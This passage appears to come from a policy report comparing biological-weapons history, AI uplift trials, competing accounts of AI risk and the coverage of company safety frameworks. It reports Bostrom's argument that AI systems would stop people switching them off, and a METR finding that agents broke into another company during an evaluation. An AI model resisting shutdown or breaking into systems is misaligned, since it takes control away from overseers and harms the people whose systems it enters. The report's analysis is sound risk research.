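| Programme | Advantages | What held it back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
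| United States | Nearly three decades of work, with expert staff | Poor coordination, repeated reorganisation, low priority | Working weapons that did not suit the armed forces |
| Soviet Union | Enormous funds and a long scientific tradition | Secrecy, political interference, scattered sites, faked results | Working weapons, but none from two decades of genetic engineering |
| Iraq | A reasonable scientific base | Party loyalists in place of experts, and fear of the regime | No working weapon |
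| South Africa | State money and freedom from interference | A director who used the programme for personal gain | Poisons for assassins, but no mass-casualty weapon |
| Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult | Money and a well-equipped laboratory | Staff chosen for loyalty, and knowledge lost when it moved sites | Several attempted attacks that made nobody ill |

Secrecy did particular harm to weapons programmes, because scientists who can't talk freely to colleagues learn slowly and repeat one another's mistakes. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons hampered later programmes by forcing them to work in secret. It did not prevent them altogether, since the treaty has no inspectors and the Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale.

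Jefferson and her co-authors checked the idea that synthetic biology makes expertise unnecessary, known as "de-skilling", against what happens in laboratories. Student teams in an international competition had professors to guide them, but members without biological training often left the laboratory work to those who had it. Amateur biologists reported that it took weeks just to learn how to measure tiny volumes of liquid. Jefferson and colleagues compare the field with aircraft manufacture, where companies use standard parts but an ordinary person still can't build a plane and fly it. They object to speakers describing a possible future as if it already existed, but they do not claim that there is no threat.

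*Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, a companion paper, points out that the leading synthetic biologists promoted de-skilling while security officials feared it. Some of the boldest promises came from scientists trying to raise money for their field, and officials treated those promises as evidence of a threat. Jefferson and colleagues cite an estimate that the United States had spent over $70 billion on civilian biodefence since 2001.

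According to Patel's write-up of a 2013 talk by Vogel, intelligence analysts made a related mistake by concentrating on written knowledge and overlooking tacit knowledge. The Belfer Center's *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science* adds that analysts had only limited, improvised contact with scientific advisers who might have corrected them.

Exaggerating how easy biological weapons are to make may even encourage people to try. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, wrote that his group had become interested in them because "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern about how simple they were to produce.

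### How far the historical record can be trusted

Five programmes are a small sample, and only one was run by terrorists. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that Aum Shinrikyo, with its money and stable premises, operated more like a state than most terrorist groups do. A group on the run would probably do worse than Aum, though a cautious one with better scientists might do better.

The sample may also be biased, because historians can study only the programmes that came to light. The record would miss a small, competent team that worked in secret and never used its weapon, which would make success look rarer than it was. It would also miss groups that gave up after a few months, which would have the opposite effect. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

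Scholars also disagree about what counts as success. In *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of the book, Jacques Hymans says that an accidental release from a Soviet military plant in 1979 might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the city. He thinks this suggests that a weapon for killing civilians is easier to make than one an army would want, since it does not have to be precise or predictable. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that the accident does not count as a weapon, because a weapon must reliably cause mass casualties when someone delivers it, and that takes much more work. Her definition is sensible for comparing military programmes, but a city's emergency planners would care more about Hymans's point. The comparison with aircraft has the same weakness, because an attacker may be content with something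 far cruder than an airliner.

Alexander Montgomery, another reviewer, argues that the Soviet programme was so badly run that its failures with genetic engineering reveal little about what a competent group could do. Tools have also changed since these programmes ended. Lynn Eden, who introduced the roundtable, points to a much easier way of editing genes that scientists announced when the book was nearly finished. She asks which skills the new tools will still require and which they will make unnecessary. The question can't be answered from history, and AI models make it more urgent because they may put into words some of the know-how that nobody had written down.

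### A trial with 153 novices

By early 2025, AI models were beating specialists in written tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A written test can't show whether a beginner with such a model could do the laboratory work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory in Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous requests switched off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt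 five tasks that together stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no teacher, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included useless ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in keeping human cells alive, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other group, but even this narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers counted.

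After seeing how few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. This analysis carries less weight than the main result because they chose it after seeing the data.

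Participants' experience somewhat supports the skills account. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what a healthy culture looks like or how to hold an instrument. The models often gave wrong answers on a task that involved analysing genetic sequences, and beginners could not recognise the errors. The people who used AI most did no better at growing cells than those who used it least.

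A second experiment found a much larger effect for work done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biological problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The two experiments measured different things, so their ratios are not directly comparable. Still, both results would make sense if the models of the time were good at supplying information but much worse at replacing practice.

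### Why the trial settles little about 2026 models

Even for the models it tested, the trial could have missed a substantial effect. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. They calculated afterwards that, because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds as statistically significant. The results make a very large benefit to beginners unlikely, but a moderate one remains possible.

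Most of the models in the trial date from the first half of 2025. GPT-5 became available about two-thirds of the way through it, and later models are considerably better. People have also had more practice with AI, and specialised biological tools make fewer of the errors that held the participants back. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as an estimate of the worst case. By early October 2026, nobody appeared to have published a similar laboratory trial with 2026 models.

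The participants' work was also easier than a real attacker's because they did not have to obtain materials, build a laboratory, join the tasks into one project or hide what they were doing. They were all beginners, so the trial did not test how much AI helps trained scientists, who are better able to spot wrong answers and ask useful follow-up questions. If skill is the main obstacle, people who already have it may gain the most from AI.

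The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports forecasters' predictions of what a stronger effect would mean. They predicted that if a future version of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. They evidently thought that laboratory skill was one obstacle among several.

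AI developers have used a different standard of proof from the trial, looking for evidence that AI doesn't help rather than evidence that it does. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. It did not claim to have shown that the model would. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent that July. The trial's estimate was too uncertain to show whether AI helps, so it does not contradict the companies' caution.

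Anthropic has since adopted two thresholds for these weapons. CB-1 concerns help with known kinds of weapon and resembles the test behind the 2025 decision, while CB-2 concerns help with novel ones. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed CB-2. This judgement is about capable groups, which the trial did not study. Anthropic also sells the model, and outsiders can't easily check its judgement because they would need access to a version without safeguards.

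### What each account would pay for

The two accounts lead to different budgets.

| Measure | If information is the main obstacle | If skill and organisation are | Against natural outbreaks and accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on AI models | High priority | Worthwhile if models begin to replace skilled help | No direct use |
| Screening of orders for custom-made DNA | High priority | Some value, as a control on materials | No direct use |
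| Laboratory inspection and oversight | Of little use against people working elsewhere | High priority | Prevents some accidents |
| Intelligence on groups and the experts they recruit | Difficult, with so many possible attackers | High priority | No direct use |
| Disease surveillance, ventilation, fast vaccines | Useful | Useful | Useful |

O'Prey and Teran recommend that governments pay for research into safeguards for biological AI models and set up AI safety institutes. Companies that make DNA to order already follow voluntary guidelines on screening customers' requests. This screening makes sense whether or not lack of information is what stops people from making biological weapons, because even an attacker with excellent instructions needs materials.

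Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would add inspections to the 1972 treaty, because even the threat of a visit disrupts a secret programme while its members are still learning. She also wants assessments to cover how a group organises its work and whether its members have worked together before. She supports jobs for former weapons scientists so that nobody else recruits them. Alex Spelling, another reviewer in the roundtable, objected that the effects of such policies would be hard to measure, and she replied that this is true of every policy against the spread of weapons.

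Montgomery raised the possibility of leaving would-be attackers to waste their time on weapons that won't work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley rejected this because the Americans and Soviets did eventually make working biological weapons, and a group left in peace might find the stability it needs to do the same. So the skills account gives reason to expect that most attempts will fail, but it doesn't guarantee that all of them will.

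Governments can fund the measures in the last row of the table without first deciding which account is right. Doctors and laboratories that report unusual illness quickly can detect an outbreak whether it began with an attack, an accident or an animal. Cleaner indoor air reduces the spread of airborne diseases, though not foodborne ones. If factories can switch quickly to a new vaccine, officials don't have to guess the right disease years ahead, as they had to when they filled the American stockpile.

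These defences work only after a disease has begun to spread, and even a fast vaccine comes too late for the first people infected, so they cannot replace efforts to stop an attack. But a well-ventilated school should have fewer children off sick every winter even if no attack ever comes, whereas excess spending on model safeguards or inspections would then bring little benefit.

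## Which accounts of AI risk compete, and what would each have governments prepare for?

Helping someone make a biological weapon is only one of the dangers people see in AI. Some researchers expect a system to escape human control, and others expect people to lose influence slowly as machines take over their work. Many want governments to deal first with the fraud and discrimination that AI already makes possible. Other researchers think AI will spread about as fast as earlier technologies did, which would leave time to manage it with familiar tools.

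A person can believe more than one of these accounts, but they call for different preparations. A government that planned from only one could end up, as Britain did in 2020, with a detailed plan for the wrong emergency.

### Sudden loss of control

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and that regaining control is very difficult or impossible. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler wrote about machines dominating humanity, and in 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing warned that intelligent machines might take charge. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later turned the worry into a systematic argument. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls the resulting view the "decisive" hypothesis, in which a very powerful AI causes an abrupt event that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

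Bostrom relies on two ideas. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that a system's intelligence and goals are independent, so a brilliant system could have a worthless goal. The second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that systems with very different goals would take some of the same steps, such as gathering resources and preventing anyone from switching them off, because those steps help with almost any goal. In his best-known example, someone tells a superintelligent system to make as many paperclips as possible. It kills people because they might turn it off and because it can make paperclips out of their bodies.

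According to this argument, a developer could cause a disaster by badly specifying a goal just once in a system too powerful to correct, even if nobody misuses the system and it doesn't malfunction. If that is right, nobody will be able to learn from the first disaster, so governments have to prepare beforehand.

Chin (2025) argues in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that most descriptions of extinction from AI are vague and seldom set out the steps from today's systems to a catastrophe. The paperclip story, for example, shows what a system might do if it could overpower everyone, but not how it would gain that ability. There is better evidence for the early steps, since METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a security evaluation. However, a break-in that people can discover and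 stop is still far from a permanent loss of control.

A government that accepted this account would want experts to test powerful systems before release and to monitor autonomous ones. It would also need the legal power to shut down a data centre, and staff who had practised doing it.

### Misuse by people

Other people worry less about what an AI system might pursue than about who is using it. Chin describes a chain of events for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model has abilities that can be used for medicine or for harm, someone uses it to help make a weapon, and the weapon kills or injures many people. A cyberattack could follow a similar course, but the attacker may need only a computer.

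The malicious-use account requires less speculation about future technology, because some people already want to attack others. Attacks could also be stopped at several points. Developers can check who their customers are, as banks do. They can also look for signs of malicious use and protect their models from theft. Governments can regulate AI as a dual-use technology, one with both peaceful and harmful uses.

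It is less clear how much AI adds to what an attacker can already do, especially with biological weapons, which also require laboratory skill and organisation. There is less doubt about cyberattacks and fraud, because the novices Zhang and colleagues tested did much better with AI on computer-based tasks.

Customer checks also don't cover people who use "open" models, whose files some developers publish for anyone to download and run. The developer can't recall the files if a model turns out to be dangerous.

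### Gradual loss of human influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that needs neither an attacker nor a machine takeover. Their argument has six steps:

1. The economy, culture and the state mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems on course by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also have to serve people to some extent because they can't run without human work and thought.
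3. As AI replaces that work and thought, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where the systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when companies use their wealth to obtain laws that make them richer.
6. Eventually people can't command resources or affect outcomes, and may be unable even to feed themselves.

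In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output, and for over a century about 60% of output has gone to pay for labour. Companies therefore need people both as workers and as customers. If AI did the work, most people would lose their wages, and companies would no longer gain by serving them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, people would regain their spending power but lose political leverage. Governments that depend on taxes from their citizens need those citizens to work and cooperate. A government funded by AI revenue would need them much less, while they would depend on it for their income.

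Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis also describes a gradual process. Many smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and lost jobs, could weaken institutions until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. By contrast, in the milder version of the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the economy could keep growing and crime could fall while people gradually lost all influence. Kasirzadeh thinks her account can reconcile researchers who worry about extinction with those who study social harms, because the social harms could be early stages of the catastrophe.

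Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes things worse. In both, people slide towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas historically people who felt threatened by a new technology have often organised against it and sometimes changed its course. Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipated this objection, arguing that companies and countries that hold back will lose out to those that don't, and that governments could use AI to predict and shut down protests. Past cases can't settle this disagreement, because no earlier technology could replace human thought so widely.

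Jedlička adds that people's expectations of powerful AI could cause a crisis before the technology arrives. He compares this to a bank run, in which a sound bank fails because its customers believe it will. If he is right, governments should also prepare for conflict over jobs and political power that arises while AI is still fairly limited.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments measure the loss of human influence by tracking the share of national output that AI produces, the share of major company decisions that AI systems make, and how complicated laws have become. They also propose human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue and faster democratic procedures. But they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because every limit requires people to give up some benefit, which gives them a reason to evade it. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan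 for stopping the process.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, dispute the forecast behind many of these fears. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they treat the invention of methods, the development of products and the adoption of those products as separate stages. Adoption is usually slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electricity because they had to rearrange their buildings around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades too, which would give people time to discover failures, write safety standards and decide who is liable for damage.

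They expect accidents, misuse and growing inequality, and in a later guide to the essay they explained that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable. Their preferred remedy is resilience, which means limiting the damage when something goes wrong and recovering quickly. For instance, they would rather improve email filters than rely on AI models to refuse to write fraudulent email, because a model can't easily distinguish a fraudster's message from a salesman's.

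Most of this preparation is useful however AI develops, but its weak point is timing. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to force companies to adopt AI quickly, and note that an AI worker, unlike a trained human, can be copied for the price of the computing power. Slow adoption could even make some dangers worse, because a criminal can start using a new tool the day it comes out, while a hospital takes years to replace its computer systems. A loss of control could also begin on a developer's own computers, before customers have adopted anything.

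### Harms that are already happening

A bank may use a biased system to decide who gets a loan, or a criminal may copy a relative's voice to ask for money. Flawed or abused systems like these harm people one at a time, and the total harm grows with the number of people exposed. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that privacy violations, discrimination and fraud with faked recordings already harm people every day.

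Researchers can count the victims of such harms and check whether a remedy works, which they can't do for an extinction that hasn't happened. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* called for an end to talk of an AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial's claim that "[f]earmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that wealthy people in rich countries worry about future suffering and overlook harms already happening elsewhere, such as online misinformation in Kenya.

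A government persuaded by this would enforce discrimination law against companies that use AI, help victims of fraud and require independent checks of systems that make decisions about people. These steps are useful, but a government that prepared only for harms it could already count would be unprepared for others. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and wanted policymakers to concentrate on more immediate problems. But the committee also said that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out and that there were no early-warning indicators for them.

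### Are single-hazard models too simple?

These accounts disagree partly about method. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, the script of a conference talk, criticises researchers for dividing the threats to humanity into separate hazards such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. These researchers look for the mechanism by which each hazard could kill everyone, estimate how likely that is, and then choose the problems that are large, neglected and practical to work on. The speaker addressed effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and thought this "simple" approach dominated their discussions.

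In one of the talk's examples, climate change has already damaged harvests when a deadly pandemic spreads through international trade. Governments cut back transport to contain it, famine follows, and society collapses. No single hazard would have caused the collapse alone, so a researcher who studied each one separately might rate them all as survivable. The speaker also wants researchers to follow disaster specialists in considering vulnerability and exposure as well as hazards.

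The criticism applies to some accounts of AI risk more than others. A model that passes every test for dangerous abilities could still help put people out of work, and a state with angry, unemployed citizens may be less able to handle a cyberattack. But the speaker concedes that people who worry about AI already use one idea from the study of complex systems, the tipping point, after which they expect AI to improve itself faster and faster.

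Defenders of simple models can reply that people can use them to decide what to do. Someone who lists the steps from an AI model to a weapon can look for the one that is cheapest to block. If every hazard interacts with every other, deciding where to spend the next million pounds is much harder. The speaker acknowledges this problem. Caution is little help when every option is dangerous. For example, proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight would reduce some risks and create others.

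The reply is convincing for measures such as customer checks, where the steps are known and blocking one does little harm elsewhere. It is much weaker when a measure against one danger increases another, because modelling each hazard separately won't reveal that. Chin recommends traditional risk assessment when one cause leads directly to the next, and methods that examine the whole system when there are feedback loops or cascading failures.

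### Where preparations agree and where they conflict

None of these authors compare their proposals in quite this way, but the causal chains suggest which measures they could share.

| Measure | Dangers it would reduce | Where it could do harm or fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing before release | Sudden loss of control, misuse and, if testers look for bias, discrimination | Does little about gradual loss of influence, since every system could pass |
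| Reporting of accidents and attacks | All five accounts give a reason for it | Slow changes may never produce an incident to report |
| Protection of model files against theft | Sudden loss of control and misuse | Few conflicts apart from the cost |
| Restrictions on open models | Misuse, and perhaps sudden loss of control | Gives a few companies more power and leaves outsiders less able to study models or build defences |
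| Monitoring of users | Misuse, including fraud | Threatens privacy and makes surveillance easier |
| Human approval of critical decisions | Sudden loss of control, gradual loss of influence and unfair treatment | Slows useful adoption, and companies have a reason to evade it |
| Rapid use of AI in defence, for example to repair software | Misuse | Makes society more dependent on AI |
| State payments funded by taxes on AI | Poverty caused by lost jobs | Makes citizens more dependent on the state |

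The accounts conflict most sharply over open models. If the main danger is a terrorist with a capable model, publishing the model's files removes most of the controls that would stop him. If the danger is that a few companies or governments will dominate everyone else, open models offer some protection, because universities, small firms and poorer countries can run them without anyone's permission. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that restrictions make society more fragile by concentrating AI in fewer hands. A government can reduce the conflict by restricting only models that exceed a set level of danger in tests, but it must then decide how much misuse it will accept in exchange for less concentrated power.

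People disagree less about testing and incident reports, so governments can start with these before deciding which account is right. But someone still has to choose what to test for. If officials ask only about weapons, testers may not check whether a model treats job applicants unfairly.

### How experts rank the risks

Experts might help governments choose. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by an international group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, catalogues dangers from biased algorithms to loss of control. Governments can't work out from a catalogue alone what to do first, and Saeri and colleagues found few systematic attempts to prioritize the risks.

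They therefore ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025 and involved 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round. The experts considered 24 kinds of risk but rated the severity only of those they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

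For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this for a future in which nobody introduces further measures against AI risks, and again for one in which governments and organisations take practical, cost-effective steps. These were the five risks with the highest average severity in the first case:

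| Risk | Average severity, 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe without new measures (95% interval) | Chance with practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9% to 26.4%) | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0% to 21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1% to 27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power and unfair distribution of benefits | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1% to 24.8%) | 11% |
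| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9% to 18.1%) | 5% to 10% |

The order within the table means little because the severity scores are almost identical. The list also doesn't support one account over the others. Dangerous capabilities could cause harm through misuse or loss of control, concentrated power resembles gradual loss of influence, and false information is already a problem. Experts gave similar chances of catastrophe to weapons and to concentrated power, so the survey can't show whether governments should restrict open models.

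The threshold for catastrophe was fairly low. It included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy. A loss of $100 billion is about a thousandth of annual world output. The 21.5% figure is therefore not an estimate of extinction risk. Forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030.

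The experts may also have been unusually worried. Some had volunteered, and only 20% of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track completed the survey. Specialists often give extreme events higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do. Saeri and colleagues say their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but one estimate could still be ten times the other.

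Experts expected practical measures to lower the average severity of all 24 risks. They still gave five of them more than a 10% chance of catastrophe: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, concentrated power, and inequality and unemployment. The last two depend heavily on who owns AI and who profits from it, which technical safeguards can't change. But the researchers left "practical measures" vague, so the experts may have imagined different policies. The researchers also didn't ask which measures would work or what they would cost. A government can't set a budget from severity alone, since a smaller risk with a cheap remedy may deserve the money first.

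The experts also chose the three risks that concerned them most from a list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% of experts chose them, followed by concentrated power with 23.5%. If the experts had chosen at random, about 12.5% would have picked each risk. The top two were chosen about twice as often as that, which is a weak basis for planning around one danger.

In free-text answers reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), specialists disagreed on the main misconception about catastrophic AI risk. One named the belief that the risk comes from rogue AI instead of slow structural harm. Another was more worried that people would dismiss catastrophe as impossible.

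### Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

Critics often say that dramatic predictions draw attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. In an interview for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, one academic praised the vivid stories in popular books about superintelligence but warned that a topic that is easy to tell stories about isn't necessarily where the greatest risk lies.

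*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 10,800 people in total, that tested whether such narratives draw attention away from immediate harms. The first and third took place in the United States, and the second was split equally between the United States and Britain. The researchers randomly assigned people to see five headlines with short introductions about either extinction, immediate harms or the benefits of AI, or to a control group that saw none. Everyone then rated various outcomes, including how capable AI was of causing them, how likely they were, and how much they would matter.

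If extinction stories distract people from immediate harms, those who read them should rate these harms lower than the control group does. They did so in only one of the seven comparisons.

| Experiment | Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| 2 | Impact | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
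| 2 | Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 3 | AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3 | AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 3 | Impact | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| 3 | Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A low P value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large, and the adjustment accounts for the number of tests. The fall in perceived impact in the second experiment narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05. This fall is the best evidence for distraction, but it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but people still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

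The experiments showed members of the public five headlines in one sitting, far fewer than they would see over years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the results count against a simple theory of distraction among individuals, but notes that they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Distraction would matter most for preparedness in those areas, because a regulator with ten inspectors can't send all of them to examine both weapons risks and biased hiring systems, even though one person can worry about both.

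A separate question for people who want stronger rules on AI is whether talk of extinction persuades anyone to act. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages at random, and the person picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Each person saw each message about three times on average.

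Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. People had to choose between messages, so the scores measure only which ones they preferred, and even the top message might not have moved anyone to write to a politician. The researchers tested only three wordings of each theme, and several work for organisations that want the public to demand more regulation of AI.

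Trippenbach and colleagues take catastrophic risk seriously, and they hope that anger about lost jobs or harm to children will lead to rules that also guard against it, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability. They accept that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots, which would satisfy many voters without giving any regulator the means to examine a powerful model. In their focus groups, people who feared for their jobs tended to see retraining as their own responsibility and rarely connected their fear with politics.

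Public concern can help get a law passed or a budget approved, but officials then have to hire engineers, obtain access to models and practise shutting systems down. Concern inside government doesn't guarantee practical preparation either, as the unusable masks in England's influenza stockpile showed.

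## Which AI risks do company policies, laws and national risk registers cover?

By 2026, most of the leading AI developers and several governments had stated in writing which AI risks they would prepare for. Developers do this in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies describing the severe risks they track and what they do when a model reaches set thresholds. Twelve companies had published one by late 2025 (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must supply a framework, and California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework.

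A risk on one of these lists gets tests, thresholds and staff. Another team may still deal with an unlisted risk, but the company has not committed to any particular response if that risk grows.

OpenAI has two lists of risks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the risks the company chose for itself. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), added in May 2026, explains how the company meets the European code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, was amended in 2026 and now closely follows California's definition. The entries for Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* and Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* describe the 2025 editions, which either company may have revised since.

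| Document | Chemical, biological and similar weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control | Manipulation | Slow or cumulative harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | Biological and chemical tracked, nuclear and radiological under research | Tracked | Self-improvement tracked, other kinds under research | Dropped in this edition | No |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, but most tiers are exploratory | Yes, but without tiers so far | No |
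| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological, known and novel | No threshold of its own | Sabotage by AI systems, and automated research | No | No |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Automated AI research, with an exploratory approach to misalignment | Yes | No |
| Meta, 2025 | Chemical and biological | Yes | No | No | No |
| EU code of practice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if a developer identifies one as a further systemic risk |
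| California, SB 53 | Yes | Yes, if the model acts without meaningful human oversight | Yes, including serious crimes by a model acting alone | No | No, because a single incident must cause the harm |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California | As in California | As in California |
| UK National Risk Register 2026 | Attacks in general, with or without AI | Attacks in general, with or without AI | Under the general AI risk, if at all | Under the general AI risk, if at all | The evolving impact of AI, as a chronic risk |

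All four companies cover biological weapons, but they differ on much else. None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is specifically about cyberattacks, while OpenAI has tracked that risk for years. No company has a threshold for discrimination, lost jobs or the gradual loss of human influence. In a survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts rated concentrated power about as likely to cause a catastrophe as weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic comes closest to covering concentrated power, because its threshold for automated research mentions rapid shifts in the global balance of power.

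The documents also set very different thresholds for harm. OpenAI's own framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Its version for regulators sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from a single incident. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean harms on the scale of threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. A chemical accident that killed 60 people would meet only the threshold in OpenAI's version for regulators.

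### How a risk gets onto the list

OpenAI is unusually open about how it chooses which risks to track. It fully tracks a risk only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable". It credits Meta's framework with informing these five tests. Meta's tests used "catastrophic" instead of "severe" and did not require the risk to be measurable. OpenAI has not published whether it thinks most harms pass, so the last column here shows what the wording of the tests implies.

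| Test | What OpenAI requires | Harms likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal pathway from frontier AI to severe harm | Dangers nobody has thought of, and collapses with many interacting causes |
| Measurable | Tests of a model can closely track its potential for the harm | Gradual loss of human influence, which depends on how society uses a model |
| Severe | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost | Discrimination and most fraud |
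| Net new | Nobody could have caused the harm at that scale, with those resources or at that cost using the tools of 2021 | Harms that older software already caused, such as biased credit scoring |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy exists | Slow harms that society could still repair, such as unemployment |

A risk has to meet all five criteria. Biased credit scoring fails the novelty criterion unless affecting many more applicants than before counts as new. Under OpenAI's wording it could, since an old harm can qualify if AI lets more people cause it or makes it much cheaper. Biological weapons, which predate AI by decades, meet the criterion this way.

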